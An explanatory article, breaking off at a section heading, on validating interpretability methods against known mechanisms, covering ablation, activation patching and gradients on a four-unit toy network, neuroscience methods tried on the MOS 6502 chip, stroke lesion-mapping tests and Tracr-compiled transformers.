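# Interpretability methods tested on networks whose mechanism is known

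## What it means to recover a mechanism

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a few simple fixed functions, and passes the results to the next layer. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs are good. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, the developers end up with a working network but no explanation of how it produces its outputs.

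A network's mechanism is the computation it performs, meaning which parts are involved, what information each part carries, and how the parts combine. Many methods exist for finding mechanisms, but the mechanism of an ordinary trained network isn't known in advance, so there is nothing to check a method's plausible explanation against. Some researchers therefore test the methods on systems whose mechanism is already known, such as a microprocessor or a compiled transformer, whose weights a compiler generates from a program. A mechanism known independently of the method being tested is called a ground truth.

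### The parts of a transformer

Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a score for every token that might come next. It first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The list has a few hundred entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer then adds something to the vector at each position in the text.

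That running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. After two layers that comes to

x₂ = x₀ + A₁ + M₁ + A₂ + M₂

where A and M stand for the contributions of the two kinds of part in each layer, attention and MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

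Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, computes a short vector from each, takes the weighted average of these vectors, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream. A layer has several heads working in parallel, and because their outputs are added together, a researcher can treat each head as a separate part. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, each of which is called a neuron. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number and multiplies the resulting list by a second matrix to return it to the stream's width. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

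An activation is the number or vector that a part of the network outputs on a given input, so it varies with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Most interpretability methods involve reading or modifying activations.

An activation with 500 entries is a point in a space with 500 axes, and a direction in that space gives the weights for a weighted sum of the entries. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), for instance, the activation (3, 1) has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Directions matter because the individual entries often mean nothing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate all the axes of the residual stream, and the matrices that interact with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons do have axes of their own, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A variable such as "this text is in French" may therefore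 lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of entries. It is an open question whether every concept has such a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists evidence on both sides and calls the idea a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

A network can be drawn as a graph, with its parts as nodes and an edge wherever one part's output feeds into another. A circuit is a subset of those nodes and edges that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. Elhage and colleagues describe a well-known small circuit in two-layer transformers without MLPs. After the tokens A B C A B, the natural next guess is C. A head in the first layer adds a record of the preceding token to each position, so the position of C also holds the information "preceded by B". A head in the second layer, at the final B, attends to the position with that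 record and copies its token, C, into the prediction.

### Parts, variables, algorithms

Someone could know a good deal about that circuit and still not understand it. They might know that its two heads matter, because the prediction fails without them. They might also know which variable the first head's output carries, namely the identity of the preceding token. They would still need to work out the algorithm, in which the two heads together look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeat whatever followed it. A method can therefore recover any of three things, without necessarily recovering the others: which parts matter, what variable each part carries, and what algorithm they run.

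The literature divides the work of recovering a mechanism in several ways, though most of the divisions are similar. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates finding the responsible subgraph from the later step of explaining what its components do. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in the interpretability benchmark *MIB*, run one contest for finding the components that matter for a task and another for finding where a hidden vector holds a given variable. Different methods performed best in the two contests, which is a practical reason for treating the two problems separately.

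The algorithm is the hardest of the three to pin down, because claiming to have recovered it means claiming that the network's calculation matches one written on paper. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives a usable criterion, which relies on a dictionary that translates the network's activations into the values of the algorithm's variables. If the explanation is right, running the network forward a step and then translating gives the same values as translating first and then running the algorithm forward a step. An algorithm that only matches the network's final outputs may fail this test, since there are usually many ways to compute one function.

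Confusion between levels of description has caused disagreements. Several groups studied small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, and gave different accounts of how the networks do it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that these different circuits share one abstract solution, and traces much of the dispute to comparisons that ignored the level of description. It takes its levels from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical realisation of that procedure.

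### Watching and intervening

A correlational method infers a part's role from how its activation varies with an input, a label or the output, without changing the network. The standard example is a probe, a small model, usually linear, trained to predict some variable from activations. If the probe succeeds, the variable is decodable from the activations, but later parts of the network may not use it.

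In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of claim using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first rung is associations, the second is the effects of interventions, and the third is counterfactuals about a single case. Their main example is a chat model refusing harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily compute it. An earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If overwriting the activations changes the refusals, that is evidence that the activations affect refusal, at least on the prompts tested. The third rung concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt if an activation had been different. Unlike a patient in medicine, a network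 can be rerun with one activation altered, so the distinction between the first and second rungs matters most for the methods discussed here.

Researchers do not always keep to that distinction in their wording. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. The study was a pilot and relied on assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs, so the figure measures loose wording more than false findings.

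The gap made a difference in research on models that do their intermediate reasoning in hidden vectors instead of written steps. Earlier work on one such model, Coconut, found what looked like a systematic search over many routes at once when it solved problems about finding a path through a graph. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a control model that lacked the feedback loop supposed to produce it. Removing Coconut's hidden thoughts altogether barely changed its accuracy on the graph problems, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but cut the accuracy of a separate copy they trained on arithmetic problems from 35.7% to 7.7%, a difference that inspecting the patterns would not have revealed.

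Much of the interpretability toolkit offers more than correlations. Ablation and activation patching intervene on the network, and gradient attribution estimates what an intervention would do. The common complaint that interpretability offers only correlations is fair for probes and for descriptions of what makes a neuron fire.

Ablation removes a part's signal by replacing it with something else, then records what happens to the output. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the part's average activation over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on a different input. Optimal ablation, a rarer variant, uses the constant that least harms the model's performance.

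Replacing a component's output with zero, with its mean, or with its value on another real input are different experiments. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) remarks that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. A head that adds roughly the same vector to the stream on every input conveys nothing about the input, but later components have come to depend on that vector, and zeroing the head removes it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a circuit needed more components to maintain its performance under zero ablation than under mean ablation. Means can also be unsuitable, since the average of many activations may be a vector that the component never outputs. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes this objection to both zeros and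 means, and it is the usual argument for using a value from a real input.

A circuit's faithfulness is the degree to which it reproduces the full network's output when the activations outside it are replaced. The choice of replacement can change how faithful a circuit appears. Language models can finish the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary", and a much-studied circuit in a small model is meant to explain how. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that this circuit scores lower when the replacements are activations from other inputs than when they are mean activations.

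Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation with its value on a second input that the researcher has chosen for the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Run it on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. Run it again on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite one activation with its saved value, and see whether the output moves from Rome towards Paris. Both prompts are English and both ask for a location, so a shift points to a part that deals with the landmark. Patching can also go two ways. Copying from a run with the right answer into a run without it tests whether a part is enough to restore a behaviour. The opposite direction, which is resample ablation with a hand-picked input, tests whether damage to the part is enough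 to break it. (Usage varies, and some authors say "activation patching" for zeroing too.)

Patching every part of a large model takes one run per part, and gradients offer a short cut. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is a slope: how fast the output changes as the activation starts to move. Multiply it by the size of the intended replacement and the product estimates the effect of the patch:

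change in output ≈ slope × (new activation − old activation)

A single backward pass through the network yields all the slopes. Barez and colleagues note that one such method scores every edge in a model's graph from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate is exact if the output is a straight-line function of the activation, but otherwise it can be far off.

### A network of four units

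All of these methods can be tried by hand on a very small network. Its input is two bits, a and b, each 0 or 1 with equal chance and independent of each other. It has four hidden units. The first three copy a, so h₁ = h₂ = h₃ = a, and the fourth copies b. The output is

y = min(1, h₁ + h₂)

When a = 1, the sum is 2 and the cap reduces it to 1. When a = 0, the output is 0. The network outputs a through two redundant units, while h₃ and h₄ feed into nothing. So the right answer is clear at every level. The parts are h₁ and h₂, each carries a, and the algorithm is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1.

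| Test | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output change, zeroing the unit alone, a = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output change, unit set to its mean, a = 0 | +½ | +½ | 0 | 0 |
| Output change, patching from a = 1 into a = 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output change, patching from a = 0 into a = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at a = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
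| Gradient at a = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients at a = 1, all-zero baseline | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

Correlation selects h₁, h₂ and h₃. It correctly excludes h₄ but wrongly includes h₃, from which a probe could read the value of a without error. More data would not help, because h₃ equals h₁ on every possible input.

Zeroing any one unit leaves the output unchanged. When a = 1 and h₁ is zeroed, h₂ still supplies the 1. When a = 0, the three copies are already zero, and zeroing h₄ never matters. A researcher who kept only the units whose individual removal changes the output would end up with an empty circuit. Each measurement is correct, but a network that can do without h₁ may still use it. Zeroing h₁ and h₂ together changes the output from 1 to 0 whenever a = 1, and no other pair has this effect. Four units have only six pairs to test, but the small version of GPT-2 has 144 attention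 heads, which make 10,296 pairs, and redundancy may involve more than two heads.

The other replacements give different results even in this network. Replacing h₁ with its mean, ½, changes nothing when a = 1, because the sum is 1½ and the cap still applies, but it raises the output from 0 to ½ when a = 0. Mean ablation therefore finds both working units when applied to one at a time, though only by producing an output that the intact network never gives. Setting both units to ½ at once makes the output 1 on every input, so it no longer depends on a, but testing only inputs with a = 1 would show no damage. Resample ablation of h₁ flips the output when a = 0 and the borrowed value comes from an input with a = 1, which happens a quarter of the time.

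Patching is the best of the single-unit tests, but it works in only one direction. Copying h₁ from a run with a = 1 into a run with a = 0 flips the output from 0 to 1, and so does copying h₂. Copying h₃ or h₄ does nothing, so patching rules out the idle copy, which correlation could not do. The flip occurs whatever the value of b in either run, as expected if h₁ carries only a. In the opposite direction, no single patch has any effect, for the same reason that zeroing failed. Even the successful patch shows only that h₁ is sufficient to switch the output on. h₂ would have done just as well, and Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding from such a result that "this is the mechanism".

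The gradient at a = 1 is zero for every unit, because the sum h₁ + h₂ is 2, which is far enough past the cap that a small change to either unit has no effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) used almost exactly this network to show that gradients and one-at-a-time removal both miss signals that have saturated. The gradient does correctly predict the effect of changing a single unit. At a = 1 it predicts that zeroing h₁ alone will do nothing, and at a = 0, where the slope is 1 for both h₁ and h₂, it predicts the effect of patching either one. Adding these estimates together gives the wrong answer for changing both units. The predicted change from switching both on at a = 0 is 2, but the true change is 1. Switching both off at a = 1 lowers the output by 1, though the predicted change is zero.

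Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a remedy, integrated gradients. Instead of taking the slope at one point, the method averages it along a straight line from a baseline to the actual values, then multiplies by the distance each value has travelled:

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂hᵢ dα

with the slope taken at the point a fraction α of the way along, and hᵢ′ standing for the baseline value. They defined it for a network's inputs, but it works equally well on hidden units. Start from all zeros and go to the values at a = 1. At fraction α the sum h₁ + h₂ is 2α, so the slope for h₁ is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 after the cap sets in. Its average is ½. By symmetry h₂ also gets ½, while h₃ and h₄ get nothing. The scores add up to 1, the full difference between the output and its baseline value, as the method guarantees.

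Integrated gradients identify the right units and divide the credit sensibly. The value ½ is harder to interpret because switching only h₁ fully on or off never changes the output by that amount. Removing h₁ changes the output by 0, and switching it on by itself changes the output by 1.

The scores also don't reveal the algorithm. With the same four units, the output could instead be y = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1), an AND gate that gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, or the average, y = (h₁ + h₂)/2. Both networks output a, as the original OR network does, and all three have the same activations on every input, so no correlational method can tell them apart. Integrated gradients also assign one half each to h₁ and h₂ in all three. Intervening in both directions does distinguish them. In the AND network, zeroing h₁ at a = 1 lowers the output by 1, while patching its a = 1 value into an a = 0 run has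 no effect. In the OR network, zeroing has no effect and patching raises the output by 1. In the averaging network, each intervention changes the output by ½.

Real transformers contain something close to the OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which contribute little in normal operation but take over when the head that usually performs the task is ablated. In one study they cite, the backups restored about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablating the usual head therefore still had a measurable effect, but it was less than a third of the head's actual contribution.

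## Neuroscience methods tried on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists, like interpretability researchers, usually can't check their methods against a known answer. The two fields also use similar methods. A lesion study is a kind of ablation, and most recordings of neurons are correlational. In 2017 two researchers tried several neuroscience methods on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

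The idea of trying neuroscience methods on a microprocessor came from *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), an essay by a cell biologist. Lazebnik wondered why some proteins seemed to become more mysterious as more papers were published about them. A school mathematics teacher had once recommended testing an approach on a problem with a known solution, so Lazebnik imagined biologists trying to repair a broken transistor radio with about a hundred components.

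In Lazebnik's thought experiment, biologists studying a radio buy many working ones, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove parts one at a time. Someone removes a wire and the music stops. The wire leads to the aerial, a long extendable metal object, which they name the Most Important Component. A rival laboratory finds radios that play without it but need a graphite object, the Really Important Component. The two laboratories argue until someone discovers the switch that selects between the components. The experiments are sound, but they give the biologists only a catalogue of parts, connections and removal effects. With it they can replace a burnt-out part, but they can't fix a radio whose parts are out of tune, because mistuning changes neither a part's appearance nor its connections. An engineer could fix it, and Lazebnik attributed the difference to language. Engineers can calculate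 with a circuit diagram because it gives the type and size of each component in standard symbols, but nobody can calculate with a biologist's diagram of arrows.

In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) tells a similar story about brain research. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, keeps the few with faulty video output, and finds that their damage overlaps on the video card. The card is necessary for video, but the neuropsychologist has no idea how it works.

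### The chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced every connection, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors. They simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall starting up, with nobody playing.

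The chip's design is the ground truth. Each game is a list of instructions in memory. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and switches on the circuits needed to carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. Then it fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

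### What the methods found

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor on, one at a time, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. All three did with 1,565 of the transistors. Another 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor is part of something like an adder, which adds numbers for whatever program is running, so the 186 are not Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors, even though each stopped only one game. A fault could do that if only one game needs the faulty circuit before its first frame. With a different set of games, the list of transistors that stop only one would probably be different.

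The 1,565 transistors that had no effect when forced on may not be idle. The test covered only start-up, and forcing a transistor on changes nothing when it would have been on anyway. Holding it off would be a different experiment, just as zero ablation differs from mean ablation in a network.

Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switch from off to on like a neuron's spike. They plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed, much as a neuroscientist plots a visual neuron's firing against some property of an image. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single neat peak. None of the five tuned transistors they show has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the transistors' activity changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

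Correlations between transistors were also misleading. In a sample of 64, the group as a whole was strongly coordinated, even though most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which would suggest that the transistors work independently. Jonas and Kording found the coordination by shuffling the recordings to simulate independent transistors. The number of transistors firing together had a very different distribution in the real recordings than in the shuffled ones. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlation and strong group coordination in nerve tissue and often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact, but on the chip it came from simple switches driving other switches.

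Averaging the activity within a region of the chip imitates a local field potential, the combined electrical signal of many neurons near an electrode. The averages had rhythms that differed between regions, and their strength fell with frequency roughly as a power law. The chip's rhythms were by-products of running the program, but in brain research, regional rhythms are often treated as a clue to how regions communicate, and a spectrum like this as a sign that the system has organised itself to a critical point between order and disorder.

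Non-negative matrix factorisation came closer to something real. It takes the table X of every transistor's activity over time and approximates it as a product of two smaller tables,

X ≈ WH

where W gives each transistor's share in a few components, H gives the strength of each component over time, and no entry may be negative. Jonas and Kording used six components, a number they chose by hand because it gave the most interpretable result, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One component followed the chip's clock and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. So the method did recover variables that the chip uses, but it gave almost no information about the algorithm, since a processor needs a clock whatever it is computing. The researchers also needed the list of 25 signals to recognise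 what they had found, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

The last method, Granger causality, tries to work out the direction of influence from recordings alone. It compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from Y's own past and one that adds the past of another signal X:

Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + aₖYₜ₋ₖ + e

Yₜ = c₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + cₖYₜ₋ₖ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + … + bₖXₜ₋ₖ + e′

If the second error, e′, is reliably smaller than e, then X "Granger-causes" Y. This does not prove that X influences Y, because one signal can help to predict another without affecting it. Jonas and Kording used a conditional version, which includes the past of the other recorded regions in both predictions, so that e′ is smaller only if X adds information that those regions lack. They applied the method to the averaged activity of five regions: two parts of the instruction decoder, the registers, the accumulator (which holds the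 current result) and the status bits (which record facts such as whether that result was zero). Only some of the results matched the processor's design.

| Result from Granger causality | What the chip does |
|---|---|
| The decoder influences the status bits | It does |
| The registers influence the accumulator | They do |
| The two parts of the decoder influence each other (Donkey Kong) | They work independently |
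| The accumulator does not influence the registers (Pitfall) | It does |

The false link may have arisen because both parts of the decoder respond to the same stream of instructions, so one part's past activity helps predict the other's.

A handful of links between five regions is too few to score a method. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) measured the links between single transistors on the same chip. The wiring diagram wasn't enough because it gives connections without directions. They changed the state of one transistor, compared every other transistor over the next half clock cycle with an undisturbed run, and counted any difference as an effect. These exactly measured effects are the study's ground truth, but they apply only to an intervention at one moment and over a very short time. Effects were rare, appearing in about 300 of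 36,000 pairs in one stretch of recording.

Wang and Kording then trained a transformer to identify cause-and-effect pairs from recordings of the undisturbed chip. They trained it on transistors from one half of the chip and tested it on the other half, where it did significantly better than Granger causality and other standard methods. The recordings evidently contain information about causes that Granger causality misses. But the transformer had to learn from many known cause-and-effect pairs on the same chip, and a researcher who could collect that many for a brain would have much less need for such a tool.

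### Is a chip a fair test?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the original study from the start. *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (Science News, 2016) reports that some people at an early presentation said they had had the same idea years before, and others said Jonas was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski, a computational neuroscientist, called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, they respond variably, and they rewire themselves as they learn. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip. Sejnowski added that the brain's software is its hardware, unlike a chip, which can run any program.

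Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. It has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and researchers can run any experiment on it that they can think of. Jonas and Kording see little reason to expect methods that failed on the chip to give more meaningful results on a brain.

That answer works well for redundancy and noise, which only make a lesion study harder to interpret, but less well for software. The difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall lies in memory, so no transistor could have been specific to either game, whereas in a brain or a trained network the connections store what the system has learned. The essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* (an LLM is a large language model) develops this objection. Engineers keep the levels of a computer separate so that someone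 designing transistors can ignore video games. Learning adjusts a whole brain or network towards better performance, which may tie its units more closely to things in the world. The essay's examples include neurons that respond to one celebrity and units in language models that researchers can turn up or down to steer the output.

This is a plausible reason to expect tuning curves to be more useful in networks than on the chip. But a neuron that responds neatly to one thing is weak evidence, because the chip produced neat responses too. Steering is better evidence because it intervenes on the network.

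Another objection is that starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, so it doesn't isolate any single function. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have meant more if the processor had been repeating one arithmetic operation, but they point out that neuroscientists can rarely isolate a function either, since even a simple laboratory task involves attention and several senses. In the slides for a talk, *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, they suggested fixes for some of the methods. Lesion studies could use targeted instructions instead of whole games. Tuning curves could relate activity to instructions across many programs, and factorisation would need far more varied data. They had no fix to suggest for field potentials or Granger causality.

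Jonas and Kording, who have been criticized for using the methods naively, describe their study as a check on naive use. They add that the methods are standard and taught in graduate courses. Still, a good neuroscientist wouldn't stop at one tuning curve, and Jonas and Kording did not use the results of one analysis to choose the next experiment. The study also had no set criterion for success, so they judged for themselves that the results fell short of a satisfying understanding.

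### Lesion studies with a planted answer

Stroke researchers largely avoid these objections by testing their methods on real patient data to which they have added a known answer. Strokes usually damage several areas at once, and the same areas tend to be damaged together because the damage follows blood vessels. Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, found that testing each point in the brain separately therefore assigns functions to the wrong places.

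In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024) mapped the actual brain damage of 581 stroke patients onto 41 areas and simulated their symptoms. In some simulations, they made a function depend on a single area and scored each patient by the damage there. In others, two areas shared the function. They then tested whether each method could find the chosen areas from the damage and the scores.

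Two of the methods look at one area at a time. Lesion symptom correlation correlates the damage in an area with the scores. Lesion symptom mapping compares the scores of patients with and without damage there. The other two begin with a model that predicts the score from all 41 areas together. Multi-area pattern prediction leaves one area out of the data and measures how much worse the predictions become. Multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis uses the model to estimate scores for patterns of damage that no patient has, and from these it calculates a quantity from game theory, the Shapley value:

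φᵢ = average over all orderings of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Suppose a completely damaged brain is repaired one area at a time. S is the set of areas repaired before area i, v is the performance with a given set intact, and the Shapley value φᵢ is the average improvement from repairing i. In the four-unit OR network of the previous section, each of the two working units has a Shapley value of ½ at a = 1.

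In the table below, the first figure in each cell is accuracy, the percentage of areas that the method correctly classed as involved or uninvolved. The second is the percentage of total credit that the method gave to uninvolved areas. In the all-or-nothing simulations, an area works unless its damage passes a threshold.

| Planted answer | Correlation | Symptom mapping | Pattern prediction | Shapley |
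|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, all-or-nothing | 33 / 92 | 48 / 88 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| One area, graded | 29 / 91 | 46 / 87 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 7 |
| Two redundant areas, all-or-nothing | 39 / 91 | 47 / 86 | 98 / 1 | 93 / 12 |
| Two redundant areas, graded | 19 / 89 | 33 / 87 | 52 / 9 | 64 / 19 |

When one area caused the deficit, the single-area methods always found it, but they also implicated half or more of the others, mostly ones that the same strokes tend to damage. Adjusting symptom mapping for overall lesion size cut its misplaced credit from 88% to 26% in the simplest case, but only from 87% to 83% when the deficit was graded. The multi-area methods did far better. Their low accuracy on two graded areas came mostly from giving a little credit to many uninvolved areas.

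Their perfect scores are less impressive than they look. With one area and an all-or-nothing deficit, the planted score is a copy of one of the model's 41 input columns, so the model only has to find it. Zavaglia and colleagues also trained the multi-area methods in two or three ways and kept the more accurate results.

Sperber and Umarova (2024), in *Multivariate mapping of brain pathology*, doubted that such simple planted answers resemble real deficits. They tried another multi-area method, the Lasso, a form of regression that tends to produce short lists of areas because it sets many coefficients to zero. In data from 180 patients, it found a single planted area almost perfectly. When they applied it to the patients' real difficulties with attention and with visual construction tasks, it produced a long list of areas that changed drastically each time they drew a new sample of 120 patients.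 The samples may have been too small. Or the real deficits may depend on many areas, in which case the simulation favoured the Lasso by planting the kind of short answer it tends to produce.

They also point out that stroke data are observational. If strokes nearly always damage two areas together, damage to either one predicts the deficit, and a model may attribute the deficit to the wrong area. The idle copy h₃ in the four-unit network posed the same problem, but a researcher can overwrite h₃ by itself, while a stroke researcher can only study the damage the stroke caused.

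In 2026, a test with random lesions set off a dispute over a related method, lesion network mapping. Damage in different parts of the brain can cause the same condition, and the method is meant to find a network that those parts have in common. Researchers use a reference map of the connections in healthy brains to find the network linked to each patient's lesion, then combine the networks of all the patients. More than 200 published studies have used the method. In January, Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues reported that it gives nearly the same network for any condition, whether addiction, migraine or psychosis. Lesions they placed at random also gave essentially the same network, as The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* explains. Every patient's network comes from the same reference map, so combining many of them mostly reproduces general features of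 that map.

The method's developers say they already knew about the overlap and correct for it by comparing the lesions behind one condition with those behind others. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users, reanalysed their data after the criticism and found results specific to each condition. Van den Heuvel does not believe extra tests can fix a method that draws every network from a single map. František Váša, a neuroscientist outside both groups, takes a middle position because the maps are very similar but not identical. The random lesions are good evidence that an uncorrected map reveals little about a condition, but they don't show whether the corrected maps are right. That would take a test with a planted answer or successful predictions for new patients.

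### Artificial networks as test subjects

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposed artificial networks as a better testing ground than a chip. They have more in common with brains, such as units that add up weighted inputs and connections that change through learning. Researchers can also record or alter every unit. Some tools wouldn't transfer, however. For example, most artificial networks have no random noise, so methods for studying noise shared between neurons have nothing to measure unless researchers add some. Oscillations and field potentials are also hard to reproduce.

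Unlike Jonas and Kording, Lindsay sees an advantage in not knowing how a trained network works. Researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and examples built by hand tend to contain the kinds of mechanism that people already expect. Lindsay would instead judge a tool by whether it leads to a prediction that an experiment confirms. Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis separates its activity into components for the digit and components for the noise. If the separation is right, deleting the noise components should improve recognition. Lindsay grades outcomes in four steps: no interpretable result, an interpretable result that suggests no experiment, one that suggests an experiment, and one that the experiment confirms. The "Donkey Kong transistors" would reach the third step, since the label implies that other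 games can run without them, but would probably fail the fourth once someone tested enough games.

However, a confirmed prediction is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer. In the four-unit network, patching h₁ would seem to confirm a researcher's mistaken belief that h₁ alone carries a to the output. The researcher would discover the mistake only by also testing h₂ or by already knowing the wiring.

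## How networks with a known mechanism are built

To get a transformer with a known mechanism, researchers have to build in the mechanism themselves. They can write the weights directly, usually with a compiler, or train the network as usual with an added penalty for departing from a chosen circuit.

### From program to weights

A compiler for transformers needs a programming language in which every instruction is something a transformer can do. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the text. The two built-in variables, `tokens` and `indices`, hold the token at each position and the position's number, respectively.

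Some RASP instructions work on each position separately, as an MLP does. Others move information between positions in two steps, as an attention head does. First, `select` compares positions in pairs and records which pairs meet a condition. Then `aggregate` averages a variable over the selected positions.

This three-line program calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

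```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For each position, the second selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, which gives the fraction of those tokens that are "x".

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
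| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | ½ | ⅓ | ½ |

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists every value that each variable could take. It then translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts. It assigns these parts to layers so that each one comes after the parts it depends on. Finally, it reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for each variable and writes out the weight matrices.

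For the fraction program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, with one for each possible token, one for each possible position, and one that is always 1. Each token or position dimension is set to 1 if that token or position is present and 0 if not. The other two dimensions are for `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and both start at 0.

An MLP fills in `is_x` by acting as a lookup table, writing a 1 wherever the dimension for the token "x" holds a 1. An attention head then fills in `frac_prevs`. At each position, the head scores every position, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get its attention weights. Tracr sets the head's parameters so that a selected position scores 100 and an unselected one scores 0. At the token "c" in the example, the first three positions score 100 and the last scores 0, so the first three get an attention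 weight of almost exactly ⅓ each. The head averages `is_x` with these weights and writes ⅓ into `frac_prevs`.

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, but a RASP program may select no positions. Tracr therefore puts a marker at the start of every text and gives it a score of 50. The marker gets almost no weight if another position scores 100, but nearly all the weight if every other score is 0.

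The finished model has two attention layers and two MLP layers, which alternate, starting with attention. The program doesn't use the first attention layer or the last MLP, so they do nothing, and a method that assigns either of them a role is wrong. The rest of the mechanism is also known, because the compiler records which variable each part carries, where it is stored, and what algorithm the parts run.

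### Why compiled networks look odd

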